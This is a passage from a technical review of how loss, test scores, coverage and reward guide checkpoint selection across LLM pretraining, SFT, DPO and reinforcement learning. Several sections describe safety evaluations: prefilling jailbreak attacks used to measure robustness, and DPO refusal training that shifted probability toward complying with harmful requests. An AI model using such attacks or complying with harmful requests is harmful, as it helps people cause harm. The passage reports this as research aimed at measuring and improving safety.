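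They propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This would also account for the thresholds in size. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss falls with the number of parameters approximately as

$$\ell(N) = \ell_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where $\ell_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes. If an ability appears when the loss falls below $\eta$, it appears at the size

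$$N = N_0\,(\eta-\ell_\infty)^{-1/a}$$

More training data lowers the loss at every size, so a smaller model can then reach the same threshold.

The 2.2 threshold applies only to this team's training text and tokenizer. Developers who use other data would have to find their own thresholds, which they can do only after some model has crossed them.

### Why the wrong options matter

Du and colleagues found that the probability of the correct option stayed at chance, while Wei and colleagues found that the loss on correct answers improved before accuracy did. Both can happen on the same multiple-choice test. Suppose an early checkpoint gives the correct letter 1% probability because it hasn't learned that the answer should be a letter. A later one gives each of the four letters 25%. The loss on the correct letter falls from 4.61 to 1.39, but that letter is still no more likely than the others.

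*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied this step from probability to score in five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy depends on how much probability the model gives the correct option and how it divides the rest among the wrong ones. A model that gives the correct option 40% answers correctly if the other three options have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has the full 60%.

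A later checkpoint can assign more probability to the correct option and still get a question wrong that an earlier one got right. For example, if further training raises the probability of the correct option from 40% to 45% but raises that of one wrong option from 20% to 50%, the loss on the correct answer improves from 0.92 to 0.80, while accuracy on that question falls from one to zero.

The team measured how closely each question's score followed training compute, using both intermediate checkpoints and finished models. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for the available options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

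The Brier score did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This qualifies the earlier advice to use continuous metrics for forecasts, since a metric can remove an artificial jump and still be hard to predict. The team suggests modelling the probability of every wrong option separately. However, those probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct answer, and the team did not show that such forecasts would work.

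### Can pretraining loss predict test scores?

Developers want to use small models to forecast the test scores of large ones. Many first predict the loss and then convert it to a test score, often by fitting a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that such a fit worked well for 18 (39%). On the rest, as loss fell, scores got worse, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

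A task's score that rises sharply only late may still improve whenever the loss falls, even though the score doesn't follow a straight line that a developer could extend. The 39% figure is therefore not the share of tasks on which loss ranks models correctly.

The choice of validation text can also change which model appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to improve faster on CoQA, a question-answering test, when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve faster when it was measured on computer code. Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids much of this problem if the training data stay the same. The problem could return if the developer changes the data partway through, as the Olmo 3 team did in moving from general text to text rich in mathematics and code.

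Results from 2026 look more favourable to loss. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters. They trained some on fresh text once, some on repeated text, and some on repeated text plus paraphrases of it. When they plotted average accuracy on five tests against validation loss, all the models fell on a single curve. They conclude that validation loss predicts ability regardless of the training setting.

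That conclusion is too broad for the hardest tasks. On GSM8K, the factual quiz TriviaQA and the programming test HumanEval, the models' accuracy was close to chance, so the team instead measured the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte. The smooth curve for these tasks therefore relates one kind of loss to another and does not show when the models would start to solve the problems.

Performance still tracked validation loss in this study when training data was repeated, although repetition often made the two diverge in fine-tuning. This is probably partly because the team tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to minimise validation loss. Their results provide little evidence about checkpoints trained well past the lowest loss.

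Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, show that lower loss can generally accompany higher accuracy without ranking the models correctly. They trained 150-million-parameter models for many epochs on only 75 million tokens. Seven also learned from altered versions of the text, for example with some tokens replaced at random or with the order reversed. All seven had lower loss and higher average accuracy than the baseline trained only on the original text, but the model with the lowest loss did not have the highest accuracy.

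| Model | Validation loss | Average accuracy on five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.000 | 41.0 |
| Lowest loss | 3.792 | 42.9 |
| Highest accuracy | 3.870 | 43.3 |

Across all eight models, the rank correlation between lower loss and higher accuracy is about 0.6, or about 0.4 without the baseline. The accuracy ranking is also doubtful, because 2.0 points of the most accurate model's 2.3-point lead over the baseline came from COPA, one of the five tests, which has only 100 questions. Chen and colleagues treat the test scores only as supporting evidence.

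These findings are compatible because Qin and colleagues averaged over tasks and compared models with very different losses, which reduces the effect of irregular tasks and noise, while Lourie and colleagues looked at tasks one at a time. Lourie and colleagues also found no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, in one set of models because the losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses. Neighbouring checkpoints near the end of a run have very similar losses, so a curve that separates weak models from strong ones may not help a developer choose among these checkpoints.

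### Reading the curves of a single run

A flat accuracy curve can lead a developer to stop training too early. Suppose a task needs five correct tokens, and the probability of each rises over four checks from 0.20 to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The loss per token falls from 1.61 to 1.05, but the expected accuracy stays below 0.6%. The model could easily score zero on a 100-question test at all four checks, and early stopping with a patience of three would then end the run. Partial credit, a larger test or the loss on the reference answers would reveal the progress. For multiple-choice questions, the developer also needs to compare the probability of the correct option with those of the wrong ones, since the loss can improve just because the model has learned the answer format.

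A smooth loss curve has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show when a behaviour becomes usable. In the five-token example, accuracy rises from 59% to 90% when the loss on the answer tokens falls by only 0.08. If those tokens make up a small part of the validation text, the average loss would change too little to notice, so a developer who needs 90% accuracy has to test for it directly.

The same problem affects tests for dangerous abilities. If a checkpoint completes a harmful task in 3% of attempts, a test of 50 attempts has about a 22% chance of finding no successes. Someone who could make 100 attempts and recognise a success would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one. Scoring each step of the task separately could give earlier warning when progress is gradual. It would help less with an ability that stays at chance until the loss crosses a threshold, as on MMLU, because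 the scores for each step could be flat too.

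## Is the best checkpoint now the best one to train further?

Most checkpoints go on to another stage of training, and the one with the lowest loss or the highest test score before that stage often doesn't give the best model after it. Both measures usually separate a strong starting point from a much weaker one, but they are poor guides to choosing among similar checkpoints. Before reinforcement learning, a better guide is often whether the model finds a correct answer at least once in many attempts.

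### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning, the later checkpoint scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

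Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. When they added random noise to the weights of smaller models, noise of the same size eventually did more damage as pretraining went on. A standard approximation shows how this can outweigh a lower starting loss. If the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight, the expected loss afterwards is about

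$$L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{tr}(H)$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the loss before the change and $\text{tr}(H)$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. Suppose that further pretraining lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.47, but the damage from a given amount of noise rises from 0.10 to 0.16. The later checkpoint is better before the change (2.47 against 2.50) and worse after it (2.63 against 2.60). Validation loss measures only the first term.

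Tolerance of random noise in the weights is only a rough guide to the effects of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning moves the weights in a chosen direction. Still, a developer can estimate that tolerance without fine-tuning the model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tests a margin-to-spread ratio, computed from the tokens a model predicts correctly. Across 72 pretrained models with 30 to 600 million parameters, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the noise level needed to raise held-out loss by a fixed amount.

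Some ways of lowering the pretraining loss may also make a model less robust to further training. Developers usually shrink the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested shorter shrinking periods, larger learning rates and an optimiser that seeks flatter regions, where the loss rises less when the weights change. In models with 20 to 150 million parameters, these methods improved results after post-training and reduced forgetting of what the model had learned in pretraining by up to 80%. A short extra stage with the flatness-seeking optimiser reduced forgetting by 31% when a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was then trained on mathematics.

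The harm from long pretraining doesn't appear in every test. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned several pretraining checkpoints on conversations. Chat models made from late checkpoints won nearly half their comparisons with the one made from the final checkpoint, so the extra pretraining made little difference. With longer pretraining, the loss on held-out conversations from the same dataset kept falling, but the loss on conversations from another source levelled off or rose slightly. The choice between two fine-tuning datasets also had more effect on the behaviour of later checkpoints. This fits the idea of growing sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the final checkpoint is a bad choice.

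### Predicting the result of fine-tuning

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, directly tested how well perplexity predicts performance after fine-tuning. They made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining on 100 billion tokens with different objectives, data mixtures and filters. They fine-tuned every version on three groups of tasks. Across all 1,225 possible pairs of versions, they counted how often each measure taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted which version did better afterwards.

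| Measure before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning (%) | Questions with retrieved documents (%) | Questions from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| Perplexity on masked passages | 70.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Few-shot score, questions with documents | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |
| Few-shot score, questions from memory | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.7 |

A few-shot score is the model's score when the prompt contains a few solved examples. Ordinary perplexity identified the better version less than half the time on all three groups, which is worse than guessing.

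A likely reason is that many of the versions had trained on objectives other than next-token prediction, such as span corruption, in which the model learns to fill in passages removed from the middle of a text. Such training can make a model worse at next-token prediction but a better starting point for fine-tuning. The result is therefore strong evidence against using perplexity to compare pretraining methods, but weaker evidence against using it to compare checkpoints from one run, which all share an objective.

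The last row of the table shows that current scores can also mislead. Few-shot accuracy on questions answered from memory predicted the better model only 46.7% of the time, even when the team fine-tuned the models for that same task. The score on questions with documents was a much better predictor for all three groups.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five measures. It was right for 73% to 75% of pairs outside its training data, but was less reliable when the two models performed similarly after fine-tuning. They suggest using it to narrow down a list of candidates. The 1,225 pairs come from only 50 models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,225 unrelated pairs would.

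Current scores can also mislead when the candidates come from a single pretraining effort. *No Second Run* (2026) ranked pretraining checkpoints after SFT and concluded that a base model's scores alone do not fully capture how much it can gain from post-training. Given enough fine-tuning, a model with a lower initial score can overtake one that started higher. A base model's scores also depend on how it is tested. Results on the same benchmark can differ greatly depending on whether the test asks for an answer directly, gives solved examples first or compares the perplexity of possible answers. On the programming test HumanEval, the ranking of these methods by score changed during pretraining. A checkpoint may therefore seem to have improved or declined because it has become easier or harder to test in a particular way.

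Loss can better predict the results of further training when developers measure it on the right tokens. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) looked for signs that a base model would become a good coding agent after fine-tuning. One measure was the loss, in bits per byte, on decisive actions in records of successful repairs. Another was how often the model, given the start of a repair, finished it successfully in at least one of 32 attempts. The team then fine-tuned three base models on the same data for 1,000 updates.

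| Base model | Loss on decisive actions (bits per byte) | Success within 32 attempts (%) | Score after SFT on SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 13.1 | 28.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 34.6 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 46.9 | 61.2 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Both measures ranked the three models correctly, but a random ranking would be right one time in six. The models also differed far more than neighbouring checkpoints do. This result supports measuring loss on decisive tokens, but it does not yet support using that loss to choose among the last few checkpoints of a run.

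### Pretraining checkpoints that generalise differently

Checkpoints from the same pretraining run can perform similarly on standard tests but learn different things from the same post-training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the Olmo 3 models.

They built six tests that take little compute and in which a superficial pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one, the prompt contains a series of additions and subtractions whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 81% of these correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets were stable throughout pretraining.

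Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the swings. The swings persisted when they replaced accuracy with the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. One further update barely changed the model's probabilities, whereas single updates often changed the text in the language-model experiment by Block and colleagues. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial methods of solving a problem compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training influence which method the model uses. In a small experiment on the arithmetic test, they could push the model toward either kind of method by choosing its pretraining data.

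They then used the tests to choose two checkpoints for post-training, one that did consistently well, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did consistently badly, at 4.9 trillion. They trained both on worked mathematics solutions and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%.

The second comparison tested safety. The team fine-tuned both checkpoints on 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, then used prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Robustness was 53% for the earlier checkpoint and 21% for the later one. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both tests than the final checkpoints of pretraining and the stage after it. However, more training improved performance on material like the post-training data, so a developer who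 tested only that would have preferred a later checkpoint.

The alignment result matters because the two models received the same safety training. However, it rests mainly on two checkpoints that Wen and colleagues chose for being far apart. GPQA's main version has only 448 questions, so chance could account for some of the 6.5-point gap there. The tests that need little compute also often disagree about which checkpoints are good: two versions of one test, both using film reviews, correlated at only 0.43. The team tried more checkpoints near the original two, and the one at 4.5 trillion tokens remained the best. Nobody has yet shown that the same tests find a better starting point in a new model.

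Fine-tuning can hide such differences until a later stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining from one checkpoint in six ways. The six branches differed only in their last 500 million tokens, which amounted to between 0.1% and 1% of the tokens already used in training. After identical SFT, the branches were within about one point of each other on instruction-following, refusals and general ability. Identical preference training then produced very different models, and so did reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer who tested the six models after SFT would have had no reason to prefer one, and would not have known that further alignment training would affect them differently.

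### High SFT scores before reinforcement learning

The most extensive evidence on the step from SFT to reinforcement learning comes from Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Models that scored higher after SFT often did not score higher after reinforcement learning. Some models that had improved through SFT even scored well below models that had skipped it, once both had gone through reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that choosing models by their SFT scores can favour simple or uniform training data. For example, training only on short solutions could raise the SFT score but often gave a worse result after reinforcement learning than training on solutions of mixed length.

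Loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k with a large k both predicted the final result better than the SFT score did. Using them instead raised the rank correlation with the final result by up to 0.5.

The success of held-out loss is surprising because, in fine-tuning studies, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was often worse at the task. But those studies measured performance before any further training. A late checkpoint can be better at answering on the first attempt but also more confident and less varied, as in the runs by Ruan and colleagues. If reinforcement learning needs variety, a checkpoint closer to the minimum of the loss may be the better one to continue from. Training for more than one epoch can still help. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two epochs on half the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement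 learning.

Longer SFT can also seriously harm the results of later reinforcement learning. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each checkpoint. The best pass@10 reached during reinforcement learning fell steadily with longer SFT, from 0.806 to 0.481, averaged over three seeds. Checkpoints with higher single-attempt accuracy before reinforcement learning tended to do worse after it. The ranking did not reverse in a larger DeepSeek model, so developers cannot assume that the highest-scoring checkpoint is the wrong one to train further.

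*SignalReasoner* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model for mathematical problems in wireless communication. Late in SFT, the training loss was still falling but the validation loss had stopped improving. Starting reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one, and the team used an intermediate checkpoint for all later reinforcement learning experiments. They attribute the difference to a loss of variety in the model's answers.

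SFT can still be useful when accuracy after SFT doesn't predict accuracy after reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found no statistically significant correlation between the two, although every form of SFT gave a better final result than none. Eight examples that taught the form of an answer with corrupted reasoning were enough to help, giving a final accuracy of 69.3%. SFT seems to have helped by teaching the model how to set out an answer, which an accuracy score may not measure.

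### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a model produces at least one good answer when sampled many times. It matters because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model has already produced, so if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no good answer to strengthen.

Suppose that two checkpoints attempt ten problems, five easy and five hard, with these made-up success rates:

| Checkpoint | Success on each easy problem | Success on each hard problem | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
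|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 35% | 91% |

A developer who wants to release a model that answers once should choose A, but B may be better for further training. In eight attempts at a hard problem, B has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once ($1-0.9^8 = 0.57$), while A has no chance however many attempts it makes.

The calculation matters for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO makes a group of $g$ attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt receives the same reward, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. Aphale and Liu show that with a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, the expected variance of the rewards within a group is

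$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

For groups of eight, the formula gives 0.14 when the success rate is 20% but only 0.009 when it is 1%. At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups contain no success. The value is also low when the success rate is close to 100%, since the model has little left to learn from that problem.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theoretical account of how this relates to the loss. They compare the probability that a model $\hat\pi$ gives to a response with the probability under the distribution $\pi_D$ that produced the training data. Their measure is the probability that a response drawn from the data is far too unlikely under the model:

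$$\text{Cov}_N = \mathbb{P}\left\{\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right\}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response and $N$ is roughly the number of attempts the developer can make. A lower value means better coverage. Generating many responses and keeping the best one can work only if good answers have adequate coverage.

Loss can differ from coverage because it keeps rising as a good response becomes less likely, even when the response is already too unlikely to turn up in the attempts allowed. Suppose one model gives the only good answer a probability of one in a thousand and another gives it one in a trillion. The second model's total loss on that answer is 20.7 nats higher, but neither model is likely to produce it in 20 attempts. *The Coverage Principle* shows that next-token training improves coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than loss on new examples. A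 lower loss is therefore often a good sign, but two checkpoints with the same loss can have different coverage.

Pass@k with a large k is a practical way to estimate coverage on problems with checkable answers, but it counts lucky guesses as successes. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses have a 99% chance of including the right answer. The measure is therefore more informative for tasks such as programming, where a correct result is hard to reach by chance.

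Developers can also change SFT to preserve coverage. *TailSFT* (2026) removes examples that the model already fits well, so that further training does not concentrate its answers on them. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* instead gives less weight to solution steps that the model is unlikely to take on its own. On logic puzzles and mathematics, this led to stronger models after reinforcement learning. Developers can also skip SFT. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to intermediate pretraining checkpoints improved both single-attempt accuracy and success over many attempts. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning mostly made the model's existing answers more likely.

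### Solution density

Another way to assess a checkpoint is to look for better models close to its current weights. If $s(\theta)$ is the task score of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small random change to those weights, the density of solutions around the checkpoint is

$$\mathbb{P}\{s(\theta+\varepsilon) > s(\theta)\}$$

*Neural Thickets* (2026) estimated how often small changes to a model's weights improve it, by making 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Improvements were more common in larger models, though a change that helped with one task often hurt another. In large models, improvements were common enough that trying random changes and keeping the best was an effective form of post-training.

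This is compatible with the finding that random noise does more damage after long pretraining. Random changes can worsen a model's average performance while a small share of them improve a particular task. The noise finding also comes from comparing lengths of pretraining, while this one comes from comparing model sizes.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, doubt that the improved versions are nearby experts. They left the weights unchanged and instead added a random bias to the model's output scores. On most reasoning tasks, choosing and combining the resulting answers worked at least as well as changing the weights. The gains may therefore come from selecting from a variety of answers. If so, solution density is partly another measure of coverage, and sampling from the unchanged model would be a simpler way to estimate coverage.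 Comparing density between model sizes also doesn't show whether it can rank checkpoints from the same run.

### The same trade-off in robots

In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) tested whether coverage matters for models that control robots. They trained some models on 200 demonstrations of one task and others on 65 tasks at once. In simulation, they could return a robot to the same starting position and let it try many times.

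Success within many attempts peaked earlier in training than success in a single attempt. As training continued, the robots became more reliable from positions they could already handle and lost their occasional successes from harder ones. B and A differ in the same way in the ten-problem example.

The team compared an earlier checkpoint with the final one, choosing pairs with similar single-attempt success but different coverage. In one experiment, both checkpoints made the same number of attempts, and the team trained a new model on each checkpoint's successful attempts plus the original demonstrations. The earlier checkpoint's successes produced the better model on both tasks. On a threading task, that model succeeded in 37.1% of single attempts and 88.6% of the time within 32 attempts, compared with 32.1% and 81.2% for the other model. Reinforcement learning and further supervised training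 also gave better results when they started from the earlier checkpoint. The supervised training used identical data for both checkpoints, so the earlier one's advantage there did not depend on collecting better examples.

The best checkpoint to start from depended on the task and on the amount of reinforcement learning that followed, so coverage alone does not identify it. Some much earlier checkpoints had good coverage but low single-attempt success, and on some tasks such a checkpoint overtook the others only after long training.

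Repeated trials are expensive on a real robot, so Sun and colleagues developed a substitute that uses only recorded demonstrations. At each moment in a held-out demonstration, they sample many possible actions from the model and measure how far each is from what the human did. The smallest errors show whether the model can still produce a good action, and the largest show how badly it can go wrong. For each percentile $u$ of the errors, they average over all moments to get $\bar Q_\tau(u)$ for checkpoint $\tau$, then rescale its logarithm across the run:

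$$r_\tau(u) = \frac{\log \bar Q_\tau(u) - \min_s \log \bar Q_s(u)}{\max_s \log \bar Q_s(u) - \min_s \log \bar Q_s(u)}$$

A value of 0 means the checkpoint is the best in the run at that percentile, and 1 means it is the worst. The average of $r_\tau(u)$ over the lower half of the percentiles measures coverage, and the average over the upper half measures reliability. The team chooses the checkpoint for which the worse of its two averages is lowest. In the threading run, this rule picked epoch 350, as repeated trials in simulation would have.

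On a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block, the rule chose epoch 46 of 200. The team tested that checkpoint and the final one with five attempts from each of 20 starting positions. The earlier checkpoint did better by 10 percentage points on single attempts and 20 points on success within five. With 100 attempts per checkpoint, the first gap could be chance, and the second amounts to four starting positions. The earlier checkpoint was ahead on both measures, so the experiment supports stopping earlier but doesn't show a trade-off between the two. The team did not train either checkpoint further as a controller on the real robot.

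### Trying the next stage first

A developer with enough compute can run a short version of the next stage from several checkpoints and compare the results. *No Second Run* did this for 23 pretraining checkpoints, with one or two epochs of SFT from each. A trial takes more compute than measuring the loss, but it tests the quantity the developer cares about. It can still mislead if it is too short or leaves out a later stage. In the robot experiments, the ranking sometimes changed when reinforcement learning ran longer, and in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the differences appeared only after the stage that followed SFT.

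Results from earlier runs can also help. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied 18 post-training runs from two small mathematics models. The runs came from different groups and used different methods, but those with the same starting model mostly improved on the same rarely solved problems. The starting model's success rate on a problem and the probability it gave to a correct solution predicted improvement only weakly. Even combined with a larger model's success rate, such measures explained only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one starting model and 24% for the other. The gains of a single existing post-trained model predicted improvement better in 17 of 18 cases.

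Those measures explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, about twice the share they explained for the gains. Final accuracy is easier to predict because it includes what the model could already do. A developer who checks a selection rule only against final scores may therefore overestimate how well it predicts gains from the next stage. The gains also depended on the base model. On problems that both models sometimes solved, the correlation between their gains was only 0.25, so a trial with one base model may be a poor guide to what another will learn.

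## What do loss and reward show in preference training and reinforcement learning?

After SFT, developers usually stop training on the token loss, and the measures that replace it predict behaviour less reliably. In preference training, the loss can fall while the model becomes less likely to give the preferred answers. In reinforcement learning, the loss is almost useless for judging quality, so developers watch the reward instead, but it can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

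### The DPO loss

For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, DPO compares the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT checkpoint:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

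Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it decreases whenever the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor than that of the preferred one.

Suppose a model responds to a harmful request either with one of two refusals or by complying. The training pair marks the first refusal as better than the second, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

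| Checkpoint | Preferred refusal | Rejected refusal | Complying | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 |
| A | 20% | 0.2% | 79.8% | 0.489 |
| B | 80% | 0.8% | 19.2% | 0.489 |

Checkpoints A and B have the same DPO loss because both make the preferred refusal 100 times as likely as the rejected response, but A complies with the request four times as often as B. The loss on held-out pairs has the same limitation because it uses the same formula.

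The ordinary token loss on the preferred refusal does distinguish the two checkpoints. Summed over the response, it rises from 0.92 to 1.61 for A and falls to 0.22 for B. A developer can treat a rise in this loss as a warning sign during DPO. The rise can also be harmless if probability has moved to another good refusal, so the developer still has to look at what the model generates.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a model can minimise the DPO loss whatever probability it gives the preferred response. Because the loss depends on the gap between the two responses' log probabilities, it is also easier to reduce by lowering the rejected response's probability than by raising the preferred one's. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 2% to 0.2% widens the gap as much as a tenfold increase in the preferred response's probability, which is impossible once that probability is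 above 10%.

### Training to refuse can reduce refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for preferred responses becoming less likely while the preference loss improves. To test its effect on safety, they trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. A judge model identified the refusals, and the team marked these as preferred. When both or neither of the responses were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred one.

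After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could have competed with refusing.

Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to compliant responses, as at checkpoint A. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so DPO was often training the model to prefer one refusal over another.

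Razin and colleagues found the same effect in a much simpler setting, with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

Their explanation starts from the vector that a model stores for each token. A token's score depends on how well its vector matches the model's internal state. Suppose that the first entry of each vector stands for negative meaning and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (3, 1), "Never" at (4, 3) and "Yes" at (-3, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its internal state in the direction of the difference, (3, 1) - (4, 3) = (-1, -2). Multiplying each vector by this direction gives the change in its score, which is -5 for "No", -10 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has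 gained the most. The negative meaning that the two answers share has cancelled out. (The example ignores changes in the vectors themselves.)

For longer responses, the team measures how similar the two members of a pair look to the model:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the preferred and rejected responses. When the team trained models on groups of pairs with different CHES scores, the groups with higher scores caused larger falls in the probability of the preferred responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these falls.

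This suggests removing pairs that are too similar. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding the ordinary SFT loss to the DPO loss also raised them, but by less. Using more varied responses, written by other models and labelled by people, caused no displacement.

The experiment used two fairly small models and an unusually high share of near-identical pairs, so it doesn't show that DPO generally makes models less safe. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless. Later work treats displacement as a general weakness of the method. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the lost probability can shift to whichever response the SFT model already favoured, even a bad one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions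 of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for changes to the objective that would prevent it.

DPO can also fail without displacement. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe an attempt to teach refusals to an earlier version of their 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model. By the end of training, the model favoured the preferred response in nearly every training pair, but it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. With so few requests, the true refusal rate could have been as high as 19%.

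In Menezes and colleagues' training log, the preferred refusals appear to have become about 5,000 times as likely, but a refusal that initially had a one-in-a-million chance would still occur only once in 200 responses. They explain that the DPO metrics compare two given texts under teacher forcing, while the model's behaviour depends on how it begins its own answer. They had more success with SFT on refusals, and the final model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out requests.

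Safety also declined during DPO in Olmo 3, a widely studied model family. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the released 7-billion-parameter checkpoints. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the share of SORRY-Bench requests that received harmful help rose from 3.0% to 5.3% in the Instruct version and from 8.9% to 12.2% in the reasoning version. This share also rose in both versions on AILuminate, a larger set of harmful requests. The team did not test whether displacement was the cause.

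### Why the reinforcement learning loss is uninformative

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the usual formula for comparing the $G$ attempts in a GRPO group. An attempt's advantage is its reward $R_i$ relative to the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Leaving out some safeguards against large changes, the loss is

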